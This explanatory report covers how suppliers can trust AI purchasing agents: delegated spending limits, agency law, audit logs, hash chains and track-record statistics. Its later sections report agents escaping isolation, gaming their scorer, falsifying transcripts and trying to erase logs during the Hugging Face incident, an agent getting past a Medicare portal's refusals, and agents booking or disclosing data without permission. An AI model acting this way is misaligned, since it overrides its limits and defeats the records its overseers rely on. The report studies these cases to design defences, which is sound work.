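Firm B's agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent. Suppose it passes on 10,000 of its 50,000 limit to a sub-agent that buys fasteners, and the sub-agent sends the supplier an order for 40,000. The order must fail because it exceeds the sub-agent's limit, even though it is within the 50,000 that Firm B originally allowed.

To find this out, the supplier has to check the whole chain. The sub-agent presents two permissions, one from Firm B to the agent and one from the agent to itself. The supplier verifies both signatures and confirms that the second permission names the sub-agent's key. It then applies the strictest terms in the chain. For *n* permissions with spending limits *l*₁ to *l*ₙ, the limit that applies is

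min(*l*₁, *l*₂, …, *l*ₙ).

The sub-agent's spending limit is the lowest in the chain, min(50,000, 10,000) = 10,000, so the supplier refuses the order for 40,000. A supplier that checked only Firm B's permission would see that 40,000 was within the limit and ship. The sub-agent can also buy only from vendors that appear on every list in the chain, and its authority ends at the earliest expiry date. If Firm B revokes the agent's permission, the sub-agent's permission has to end too.

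Each delegation may only narrow the scope, because all of the authority comes from Firm B. An agent with a limit of 50,000 cannot give a sub-agent a limit of 60,000, because it has no authority over the extra 10,000. If it could, anyone who hijacked the agent could escape its limit by creating a sub-agent with a higher one.

Narrowing each permission does not by itself limit the total. An agent with a limit of 50,000 could create six sub-agents with 10,000 each, and every permission would be narrower than its own, but together they would allow 60,000. To prevent this, someone has to subtract each grant from what remains of the 50,000. AP2 avoids part of this problem by forbidding an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one. But this rule works only if the shopping agent obeys it, and the protocol otherwise treats that agent as a potential attacker.

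There are still no common standards for onward delegation. AP2's designers say their mandates could in principle support it, but the current version does not include it. South also finds no clear mechanism for narrowing the scope when agents pass tasks to one another. ISACA recommends that organisations map which agents can call which others, where the scope narrows and which credentials each step uses. An auditor would test the map by trying to trace one finished task back to the original human request.

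### What a valid permission proves

If the supplier has checked a permission covering the order for 40,000, it has good evidence that Firm B agreed to be bound by orders of this kind, so Firm B would find it hard to claim later that its agent had no authority. The permission also caps how much the agent can commit Firm B to, as long as someone enforces the limits. This cap mainly protects Firm B, and the supplier can still lose the full 36,000 on an order within the limits.

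A valid permission does not show that Firm B needs the goods or that its agent chose well. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a 2026 study in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A purchasing agent could do the same without going over budget. Firm B would have to pay for the overpriced goods, but a dissatisfied buyer is more likely to dispute an invoice.

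How much a scope check raises the chance of payment depends on how many bad orders exceed the agent's authority. In the earlier example, checking signatures removed 100 impostors and left 800 good orders and 100 bad ones, so the chance of payment was 0.89. Suppose that 30 of the bad orders exceed the agent's authority and Firm B would refuse to pay for them, while all the good orders are within the agent's authority. Checking the scope removes those 30, which raises the chance of payment to 800 / 870, or 0.92. Shipping then has an expected value of about +780.

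The check must catch at least 12 of the 100 bad orders to bring the supplier above its 0.9 threshold. It would catch none if all 100 came from customers that later ran out of money, because an insolvent firm can still issue a valid permission.

### Actual and apparent authority

In US agency law, an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes its principal wants, based on what the principal has told it. Cheong and colleagues explain that when an agent acts within its authority, the principal bears the consequences, even if the agent makes a mistake or a decision the principal would not have made. If the same rule applied to Firm B's software, Firm B would have to pay for an order within the limits even if the agent had misread a stock figure.

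A principal can also be liable for an order it did not authorise. An agent has apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads the other party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Suppose Firm B tells the supplier that its agent handles all purchasing, but privately limits the agent to 10,000 per order. If the supplier accepts an order for 40,000 without knowing about the limit, it would have a good argument that Firm B must pay.

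The agent cannot create apparent authority through its own claims. The supplier cannot rely on the words "buying for Firm B" in a message unless Firm B did something to make them believable, such as introducing the agent or paying for its earlier orders. A written permission can also weaken the supplier's position, because a supplier that has seen a limit of 10,000 can no longer reasonably believe that the agent may order 40,000.

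It is unclear how well these rules fit AI agents. Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the application's developer and the user all influence what an AI agent does. They add that an AI agent cannot reliably fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. The threat of liability cannot deter it either, because it has no assets or reputation to lose.

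Most of these objections are about the duties an agent owes its principal, which are not the supplier's main concern. Apparent authority depends on what Firm B did and what the supplier reasonably believed, so it may apply to software more easily than those duties do. A court could also treat the agent as Firm B's tool and the order as Firm B's own act.

### The receiving site's permission

Firm B can authorise an agent to act on its behalf, but that does not oblige anyone else to deal with the agent. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, tests whether a website's refusal is legally binding. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

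In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop accessing Amazon's site while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge found Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The order never took effect because it was suspended during the appeals process.

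On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the court reasoned that the hacking law concerns access by a person and that Perplexity's agent is "a tool, not a person", so it was the customer who accessed Amazon. The judges relied on how Comet works. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the customer's own browser communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions in return.

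The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), but the lawsuit continues. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint and allowed its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

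The August ruling did not give agents a general right to use websites. The court limited it to the evidence before it, and Mondaq notes that site owners can still restrict agents through their terms of service and technical measures. United Airlines, for example, announced a ban on unauthorised personal AI agents on 11 November 2026. According to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline warned that sharing login details with these agents could expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases. It added that using an agent to check in could break federal rules, because passengers must themselves confirm that their bags contain no banned items.

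Colhoun explains in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that a traveller cannot authorise an agent to deal with United simply by giving it account access. Travellers can still use AI to compare fares, but a person has to complete the booking. United reserves the right to cancel agents' bookings without notice. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, told CBS News that the airline wants to keep control over how customers book and to avoid the cost of automated searches.

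Other companies have chosen differently. Biometric Update reports that Delta lets agents book through customers' authenticated accounts and holds the customers responsible. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, while Walmart has partnered with it, according to *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* in The Indian Express. The supplier can also set its own terms, for example by accepting orders only from agents that present a signed permission and refusing credit to the rest.

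### Stated and enforced limits

Firm B can write "never spend more than 50,000 a month" in its agent's instructions. This is a stated limit, which works only if the model follows it. A limit is enforced if something outside the model, such as Firm B's payment system or the supplier's order software, refuses any order that would take spending over it.

Evidence from 2026 shows why stated limits are not enough. Cheong and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data when someone other than their owner asked. One agent recognised that it should consult its owner before acting on an outsider's request, then acted without doing so. Providers have trained models to prioritise some instructions over others, but Cheong and colleagues say deployed agents still fail in these ways.

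In another example, closer to commerce, Meta employees testing Muse complained that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, according to internal messages that Reuters obtained and Biometric Update describes. Meta called the problems "isolated incidents". These cases show that agents can exceed their authority but not how often they do.

The supplier should therefore get a signed statement of the agent's limits from Firm B and use conventional software to check each order against them. The software would then reject an order for 60,000 whether the agent had misunderstood its instructions, ignored them or received false ones from an attacker.

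Enforcement works only for limits that someone thought to set. ISACA distinguishes the scope an agent has from the scope it exercises, meaning what it does with its access. In its example, an agent with permission to draft replies to support tickets also looks up customers' purchases, compares them with billing records and searches the complaint logs to improve its drafts. Its credentials allow each step, so no check fails, but nobody approved that use of the data. The organisation can discover this only if it keeps records of what the agent did.

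## Audit logs: what the agent did

Day 30 passes without payment, and Firm B tells the supplier that it never wanted the goods. The firms now disagree about what happened inside Firm B's software a month ago. An audit log is a time-ordered record of what an agent did that others can check later. With a good one, an investigator could tell whether the agent misread a stock figure, followed an instruction hidden in a catalogue, or did what Firm B had asked.

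### What a useful entry holds

Each entry should let a stranger work out who did what, for whom and with what result. The table shows the entry for the supplier's order.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 October, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Agent | The purchasing agent, identified by its public key |
| Principal | Firm B |
| Permission used | October permission, up to 50,000 a month |
| Input | Stock report listing 12 units; the supplier's price list |
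| Action | Ordered goods for 40,000 on 30-day credit |
| Result | The supplier accepted the order |

The input is often the most useful field in a dispute. If the stock report listed 12 units when the warehouse held 1,200, the agent ordered sensibly on bad information, and Firm B should find out who wrote the report. Without the input, the log would show only that the agent ordered goods nobody needed. The permission field lets a reader repeat the scope check. The agent field is useful only if each agent has its own key.

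The log that Nguyen and Husain built alongside their identity checks records the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the details sent to the tool. It does not yet record the prompt, the model's reasoning, its output or who delegated the task. Even a fuller log may not be enough to explain a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers also keep system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give both to investigators on request.

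A log can also reveal conduct that no rule could sensibly forbid. In Nguyen and Husain's simulated universities, one request might read a student's private data from two offices. That could be an attempt to profile the student or an ordinary task that needed data from both offices, and a rule that blocked the first would also block the second. Their system therefore allows the request and flags it for someone to review.

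### A chain of hashes

Firm B could edit its log after the dispute began. Hashes can reveal such edits, just as they can reveal changes to a system prompt. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a modern hash function such as SHA-256. But if Firm B stored only a separate hash beside each entry, it could change an entry and its hash together. In a hash chain, the software computes each hash from the current entry and the previous hash, so each hash also depends on all earlier entries.

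You can check a toy version by hand. Each entry's hash is the remainder after adding the amount in thousands to three times the previous hash and dividing the sum by 97. The starting hash is 0. The last column shows what happens if someone changes the order in entry 2 from 40,000 to 4,000.

| Entry | Amount | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Firm B approves a budget | 50,000 | 50 | 50 |
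| 2. The agent places the order | 40,000 | 93 | 57 |
| 3. The agent records the delivery | 40,000 | 28 | 17 |
| 4. The agent records the debt | 40,000 | 27 | 91 |

For entry 2, the original calculation is 3 × 50 + 40 = 190, which leaves a remainder of 93. With the smaller amount it is 3 × 50 + 4 = 154, which leaves 57. A checker who recomputes the hash would get 57, find 93 in the log and know something was wrong. If the forger also replaced 93 with 57, the mismatch would move to entry 3, where the checker would get 17 and find 28. To remove every mismatch, the forger has to recompute all the later hashes, and the chain then ends in 91 instead of 27, which anyone who had written down the original final hash would notice.

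The toy function would not stop a real forger, because it has only 97 possible results. For example, an order for 137,000 gives the same hash as one for 40,000. SHA-256, by contrast, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results.

Real systems usually also sign each entry. In a short test, Nguyen and Husain changed fields in the entries and forged a signature, and their verification program detected each change at the entry where it was made. But they acknowledge that anyone with the organisation's signing key could write a different history that passes every check. This matters to the supplier because Firm B has that key and is the party with a reason to rewrite the log.

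Their program also didn't detect when entries were deleted from the end. If Firm B removed entries 3 and 4, the remaining hashes, 50 and 93, would still be correct, and the chain doesn't record how many entries it should have.

Firm B can close both gaps by giving the latest hash to someone else. If it sends the supplier a note that the log has four entries and ends in 27, it cannot later rewrite or shorten that history without contradicting the note. The note protects only the entries made before it, so a firm that sends a hash once a day can still rewrite up to a day's entries. A dishonest firm could also keep two chains and send the hash of one to the supplier and the hash of the other to its auditor. The supplier and auditor would discover this only by comparing the hashes they received.

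It is not obvious who should hold the lodged hash for years. In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) considers who could vouch for shared evidence about a network of agents and finds a weakness in each candidate. A person may leave, a single service may shut down, and a blockchain may halt or split. He proposes using several blockchains, but his company's system does not do so yet. A simpler option is for the supplier to keep its own copy, since it is the party that will need the hash.

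### Merkle trees

To check that its order is in a hash chain, the supplier has to check every later entry up to the lodged hash. There could be a million of these entries, and Firm B would not want to reveal what it buys from the supplier's competitors. A Merkle tree avoids both problems.

With four entries, Firm B first hashes each one separately to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together to get a single hash for the whole log, called the root, which it lodges with the supplier. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, Firm B sends the supplier the entry along with A and CD. The supplier:

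1. hashes the entry to get B,
2. hashes A and B together to get AB,
3. hashes AB and CD together and compares the result with the root.

If they match, the entry was in the log when Firm B lodged the root. The proof needed two hashes for four entries, and each further hash doubles the number of entries it can cover. A proof with 20 hashes, which takes 640 bytes with SHA-256, can therefore cover 2²⁰ entries, or about a million.

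The supplier sees its own entry and 20 hashes, but a hash hides only what a reader cannot guess. If a neighbouring entry contained only a whole amount below 100,000, the supplier could hash every possible amount and find the match. Firm B should therefore add a random secret to each entry before hashing it. Kroehl similarly uses secret keys to hide the parties' identities in his permanent records. Destroying the key makes the record untraceable to a party. He proposes this as a way to reconcile permanent records with the right to erasure in EU data protection law.

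An inclusion proof shows only that one entry is in the log, so the supplier cannot infer from it that the agent placed no other orders that month.

### Integrity, completeness, truth and access

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still mislead, because hashes and signatures protect only one of four properties that a counterparty needs.

| Property | Meaning | How Firm B's log could fail |
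|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the entries since they went into the log | Someone changes 40,000 to 4,000 |
| Completeness | Every relevant action has an entry | The agent places a second order through an employee's login, which the log does not cover |
| Truth | The entries match what happened | The agent records a payment that its bank rejected |
| Access | The counterparty can see the entries it needs | Firm B refuses to show them |

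The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how hard the last three can be, even for expert investigators with an operator's help. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether they could break into software. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

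METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. These records were incomplete because agents had also used other message boards, and because restarting an agent's workspace erased recent activity from its transcript. Some agents tried to trigger restarts to erase that activity, though METR saw no sign that they succeeded in the period it studied. When METR pointed out gaps in the first data it received, OpenAI supplied a much broader set.

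How much a reassuring report should count depends on how complete the logs are. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that finding no bulk extraction of data in the reviewed logs does not mean that no data left. Similarly, if a search of Firm B's log finds no second order, there may still have been one that was not logged.

Some entries were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while the system ran another. The agents developed this technique because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts. METR saw only small-scale tests of it but could not rule out more sophisticated uses. METR's automated search missed one falsification by the agent that started the message board.

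The false entries did not completely defeat the investigation, because the agents had to prepare the deception with steps that stayed visible in their transcripts. Several agents also realised that the log copies they could edit in their own workspaces were not the authoritative ones. This supports keeping the main log where the agent cannot write to it, a rule that also applies to purchasing agents.

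Reading the records was much harder than making them. Adding an entry took about 24 microseconds in Nguyen and Husain's test. METR used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days on OpenAI's premises, and still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the credits, set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects that a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months. A supplier disputing a 40,000 invoice cannot expect an investigation on this scale.

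### When only the operator has the log

If an agent writes its own log, the log can be no more accurate than the agent's understanding of what it did. An agent that mistakes an error message for a confirmation will record a confirmation. Firm B can avoid this by routing the agent's requests through conventional software that logs each one. Firm B still decides which entries to keep, when to read them and whether to tell anyone about them.

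On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal had refused some of the agent's requests for information, and the agent found a way around the blocks. It reached public and non-public files, though OpenAI reported no evidence that it had seen patient records. A log of only successful actions would have missed the refusals, which could have warned someone that the agent was going too far.

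Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to describe what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government had not detected the break-in on its own, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would look into why.

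The records existed throughout, but they were no use to the Australian government until OpenAI had searched them, understood what it found and decided to send the email. If Firm B took as long to tell the supplier that someone had hijacked its purchasing agent, the supplier would find out more than seven weeks after the payment date.

OpenAI was also slow to connect its records with the attack on Hugging Face. Its technical report dates unexpected communication between its agents to May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, the same day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials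 and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Hugging Face had its own logs, so it did not have to wait for OpenAI's account. Its investigators used the logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026). The supplier should likewise keep its own copy of everything it receives from Firm B's agent, including the order, the signature, the permission and the time.

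### Receipts and records that others can recompute

Two separate logs can contradict each other, leaving an outsider to decide which to believe. A receipt signed by both parties avoids this problem for the facts it covers. In the system Kroehl describes, a record of an interaction needs signatures from two different keys, and a Merkle root of the records goes on a public blockchain. Neither party can invent or alter a record alone, but the two can still do so together, and a record they both signed may be false.

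Receipts have a more awkward weakness in credit sales. The supplier most needs to prove a default, but a buyer that defaults has no reason to sign a record of it. The supplier should therefore ask Firm B to sign a promise to pay 40,000 by day 30 before shipping, while Firm B still wants the goods. On delivery, the supplier asks for a signed confirmation that the goods arrived. When Firm B pays, it gets a signed receipt from the supplier or the bank. Each side then has the documents it would need in a dispute. If Firm B cannot produce a payment receipt, the signed promise counts against it.

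Some conclusions need no signature because anyone with the same records can work them out again. For example, an auditor who has the signed permission, the signed order and the running total can check whether an order for 40,000 falls within a limit of 50,000, and should get the same answer as the supplier's software. Kroehl wants to apply this to marketplaces, so that traders can check for themselves whether an operator followed its own published admission rules.

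Recomputation works much better for fixed rules than for an agent's judgement. A model's responses vary, so rerunning it does not show why it chose a particular vendor last month. Recomputation also reproduces any error in the inputs.

There is still little evidence from practice. Kroehl's paper comes from MolTrust, the company that runs the system. He reports that its registry held only dozens of agents and that nobody had yet tested its defences against large-scale attacks. The checks on marketplace rules run only as a demonstration, and a single organisation still operates the registry.

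### The model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An operator that saves it has another kind of log, which may contain the model's motives as well as its actions.

After reading the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face case, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. It also found that agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. An investigator who saw only the agents' actions might have concluded that they broke in to steal the answers to their test. In the supplier's dispute, the agent's reasoning might show whether it misread the stock report or read it correctly and ordered early to use up its monthly budget.

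However, the model generates the reasoning as text, and nothing guarantees that it matches what produced the decision. In product experiments by Laurito and colleagues, some models tended to pick whichever option came first. A purchasing agent with the same habit might write that it chose a vendor for its prices. Firm B could test this by giving the agent the same offers in a different order. If the agent chose whichever vendor was now first and again wrote that price was the reason, its explanation would be unreliable. The supplier cannot run this test because it does not control the agent.

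The reasoning in the Hugging Face case may have been more informative than usual, because the agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, although a scoring program with full access could have read that too. One of them wrote that its thoughts were not necessarily logged. METR is not sure why they behaved this way. One explanation it offers is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, so they may not have learned to treat it as affecting their score.

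If that explanation is right, written reasoning is useful evidence partly because nobody rewards models for making it look good. Suppliers could make it less useful by demanding it as proof of good faith, since developers would then have a reason to train agents to write reassuring reasoning. This is conjecture, but it is a good reason to use the reasoning for investigating incidents and not for credit decisions.

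METR also could not always tell what a passage meant. OpenAI let it publish no more than thirty verbatim excerpts, to protect intellectual property, and METR had to paraphrase others. Firm B would have a similar objection, because its agent's reasoning might reveal the highest price the firm was willing to pay.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee how it operates. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide or deploy these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

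These duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as assessing an individual's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The supplier would gain little from the Act's logging duties in any case. An agent that buys parts for a company is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the Act gives the authorities access to a provider's logs, but not the companies that trade with the provider's customers. The duties could even apply to the supplier, if it used AI to assess a sole trader's credit.

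Auditability, another of the ten principles from the Singapore meeting, is not legally binding but applies to all kinds of agents. Under it, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it works and afterwards. Developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts so that somebody notices a problem before a dispute begins.

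When several agents work together, the principle makes the operator of the coordinating system responsible for keeping their records consistent. Nobody has that role between Firm B and the supplier. The supplier also isn't an authorised party unless Firm B makes it one, so it has to get its rights from the contract. It could ask for access to the log entries about its own orders, a retention period that outlasts any likely dispute, and a requirement that Firm B report problems with its agent within a few days.

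### What a log is worth before the deal

When the supplier decides whether to ship, the log of this order cannot yet include the payment. Logs can affect the decision in only two ways. Records of earlier orders can help the supplier estimate the chance of payment, and the supplier may expect that someone will later use the logs to hold Firm B to account.

Better records may let the supplier recover some of its money after a default. Suppose that, with signed receipts, it recovers 10,000 on average after legal costs. Its loss *L* then falls from 36,000 to 26,000, which lowers its reliance threshold from 0.9 to 26,000 / 30,000, or about 0.87. In the earlier example where impostors sent half of the bad orders, a valid signature raised the chance of payment to 0.89, just below the original threshold. The possibility of recovery raises the expected value of that order from −444 to about +670,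 although Firm B is no more likely to pay.

Accountability may also make payment more likely. A buyer that agrees to sign receipts and lodge its hashes gives up the chance to deny the order later. This hardly matters to a buyer that means to pay, but it deters one that plans to claim its agent acted without permission. It does not deter a buyer that expects to be insolvent by day 30, or a fraudster who will have disappeared by then.

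The deterrent has to work on the people who run Firm B, not on the agent. The agents in the Hugging Face incident expected a scoring program to read their transcripts, and at least a fifth of the agents METR studied responded by taking an interest in how to tamper with the transcripts.

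## Track records: how often the agent has performed

Suppose Firm B shows the supplier signed receipts for the last 29 orders that its agent placed on credit with other vendors. Firm B paid for all 29 by day 30. These outcomes are the agent's track record. Assume for now that the receipts are genuine and that Firm B has left out no unpaid orders, which only a complete log could confirm. The supplier wants to know whether this record puts the chance of payment above its threshold of 0.9.

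### A clean record

An agent with a perfect record may still fail sometimes. If it left 5% of its orders unpaid in the long run, it would have a 23% chance of paying for 29 in a row. But the supplier can work out how high the failure rate could be before such a record became implausible.

Let *q* be the chance that any one order goes unpaid. If *q* is the same for every order and the outcomes are independent, the chance of *n* payments in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *q* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

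(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The last column of the table gives the expected value of shipping the order for 40,000 if the failure rate were at the limit.

| Orders, all paid | Upper limit on failure rate | 3/*n* | Expected value of shipping at the limit |
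|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.3% | 33.3% | −7,325 |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% | +74 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | +2,020 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | +3,601 |

So 29 clean orders is the shortest record that puts the limit below 10%, as the supplier's threshold requires. Putting it below 1% takes 299 clean orders. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses the same rule to plan its tests and concludes that a few hundred clean runs are needed to claim that damage occurs in under 1% of runs.

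The limit means that an agent with a failure rate above 9.8% would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the agent's failure rate is below 9.8%.

A bare claim of "0% defaults" is much less useful, because it could mean none out of five or, after rounding, two out of 500. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found a similar problem in zero and near-zero results that AI developers published. An OpenAI figure counted repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic figure counted different tasks with 30 attempts at each. The supplier should ask Firm B how many orders the figure covers and what counted as a default.

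### Records that include failures

If the agent has some unpaid orders, the supplier can combine the record with its own starting estimate, which was 0.80 in the earlier examples. The usual method, the beta-binomial update, treats that estimate as if it came from imaginary past orders, *a* of them paid and *b* unpaid. After *s* real payments and *f* real failures, the estimated chance of payment is

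(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*).

Four imaginary payments and one imaginary failure give a starting estimate of 0.80. Sixteen imaginary payments and four imaginary failures give the same estimate, but a supplier would use these larger numbers if it were surer of the estimate and needed more evidence to change it.

| Record of 29 orders | Estimate starting from 4 paid, 1 unpaid | Estimate starting from 16 paid, 4 unpaid |
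|---|---|---|
| 29 paid | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 28 paid, 1 unpaid | 0.94 | 0.90 (just below the threshold) |
| 27 paid, 2 unpaid | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 26 paid, 3 unpaid | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The expected value of shipping depends only on this estimate, so a supplier that cares about its average result can compare the estimate with 0.9. Starting from five imaginary orders, it would need only five clean orders to reach the threshold. The 95% limit requires 29 because it guards against a lucky record and doesn't count what the supplier believed beforehand. A supplier that could go bankrupt from a single default has good reason to use the stricter test.

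The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this limit to records with failures. One unpaid order out of 29 raises the upper limit on the failure rate from just under 10% to about 15%. The agent would then need 46 orders in total, with no further failures, to bring the limit back below 10%.

### When the agent has changed

These formulas assume that the same unchanged agent handled all 29 orders. If Firm B replaced the agent's model after order 20, then on a strict reading only the last nine orders are evidence about the current agent, and the limit rises to 28%.

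That may be too strict. If the main danger is that Firm B runs out of money, the first 20 orders still count, because the firm's bank balance does not depend on which model places its orders. They count for much less if the danger is that the agent buys things Firm B doesn't want and Firm B then disputes the orders. As a rough compromise, the supplier could count each of those 20 orders as half an order. That would give it 19 orders and a limit of about 15%, though the one-half weight is a guess.

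Changes other than a new model also matter. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, assume a fixed configuration, including the software around the model and the environment it works in. Even the wording of a request can matter. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that many did worse when an instruction was rephrased without changing its meaning, though most of the models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats.

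Firm B may not know when its agent changed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. Nine let business users choose between models from different providers, and another, HubSpot's Breeze, selects the model automatically. The supplier should ask Firm B to date every change it knows of, and treat a record with no such dates as weaker evidence than its length suggests.

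### Repeated trials of the same task

The formulas also assume that each order has the same chance of success, independent of the others. To test this, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and ran each one 20 times per model. A run counted as a success only if the agent left the company's records in the correct state.

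Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5% of runs, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on only 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% and succeeded in all 20 runs on 17.6% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks, but in all 20 runs on 11%.

These falls are steep, but Claude Opus 5's second figure is surprisingly high. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task and the runs were independent, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about three tasks in 10,000. It must therefore be almost certain to succeed at some tasks and very likely to fail at others. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that multiplying a single-run success rate by itself gives the chance of repeated success only when runs are independent, and they often aren't.

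As a result, a long record can contain little information. Milletarì and Kundu show this by separating two sources of uncertainty. Suppose a tester draws *M* tasks at random and runs each one *N* times. The variance of the average success rate, a measure of how far it could be off by chance, is

(τ² + *w*/*N*) / *M*.

Here τ² measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks, and *w* measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. More runs of each task shrink only the part of the error that comes from *w*. If an agent always succeeds at half of all tasks and always fails at the rest, *w* is zero and τ² is 0.25. With ten tasks, the standard error is then about 16 percentage points whether the tester runs each task once or 20 times. If all 29 of Firm B's orders were for the same bolts from the same vendor, the supplier has seen the agent do one task 29 times.

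An agent's results can still vary widely from run to run. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gave 12 models 73 aircraft emergency tasks, three times each. In 30.6% of the model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Two models each averaged about 59%, but one succeeded in all three runs on 51% of tasks and the other on 42%.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose considerably. One of their measures, outcome consistency, averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, while an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. A supplier should therefore accept a consistency score only if it comes with the success rate.

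### Small orders and easy ones

Suppose Firm B's 29 orders were each worth about 500. Their total would be about 14,500, much less than the 36,000 the supplier would lose on the new order if Firm B didn't pay. A firm short of cash can often pay 500 when it can't pay 40,000. If Firm B pays 99% of its small orders and 80% of its large ones, there is about a three in four chance that it pays all 29 small orders, yet the supplier would still lose an average of 4,000 by shipping the large order. A buyer could also pay small invoices on purpose to build up trust before a large default.

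Technical skill may not carry over to bigger jobs either. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 runs and found that reliability fell more than proportionally as task complexity rose. Complexity depended on both a task's length and its subject. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of runs on retail tasks but 8.3% on car insurance. An overall average for that model would be a poor guide to either. Milletarì and Kundu write that "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix", so more small orders won't fix this problem.

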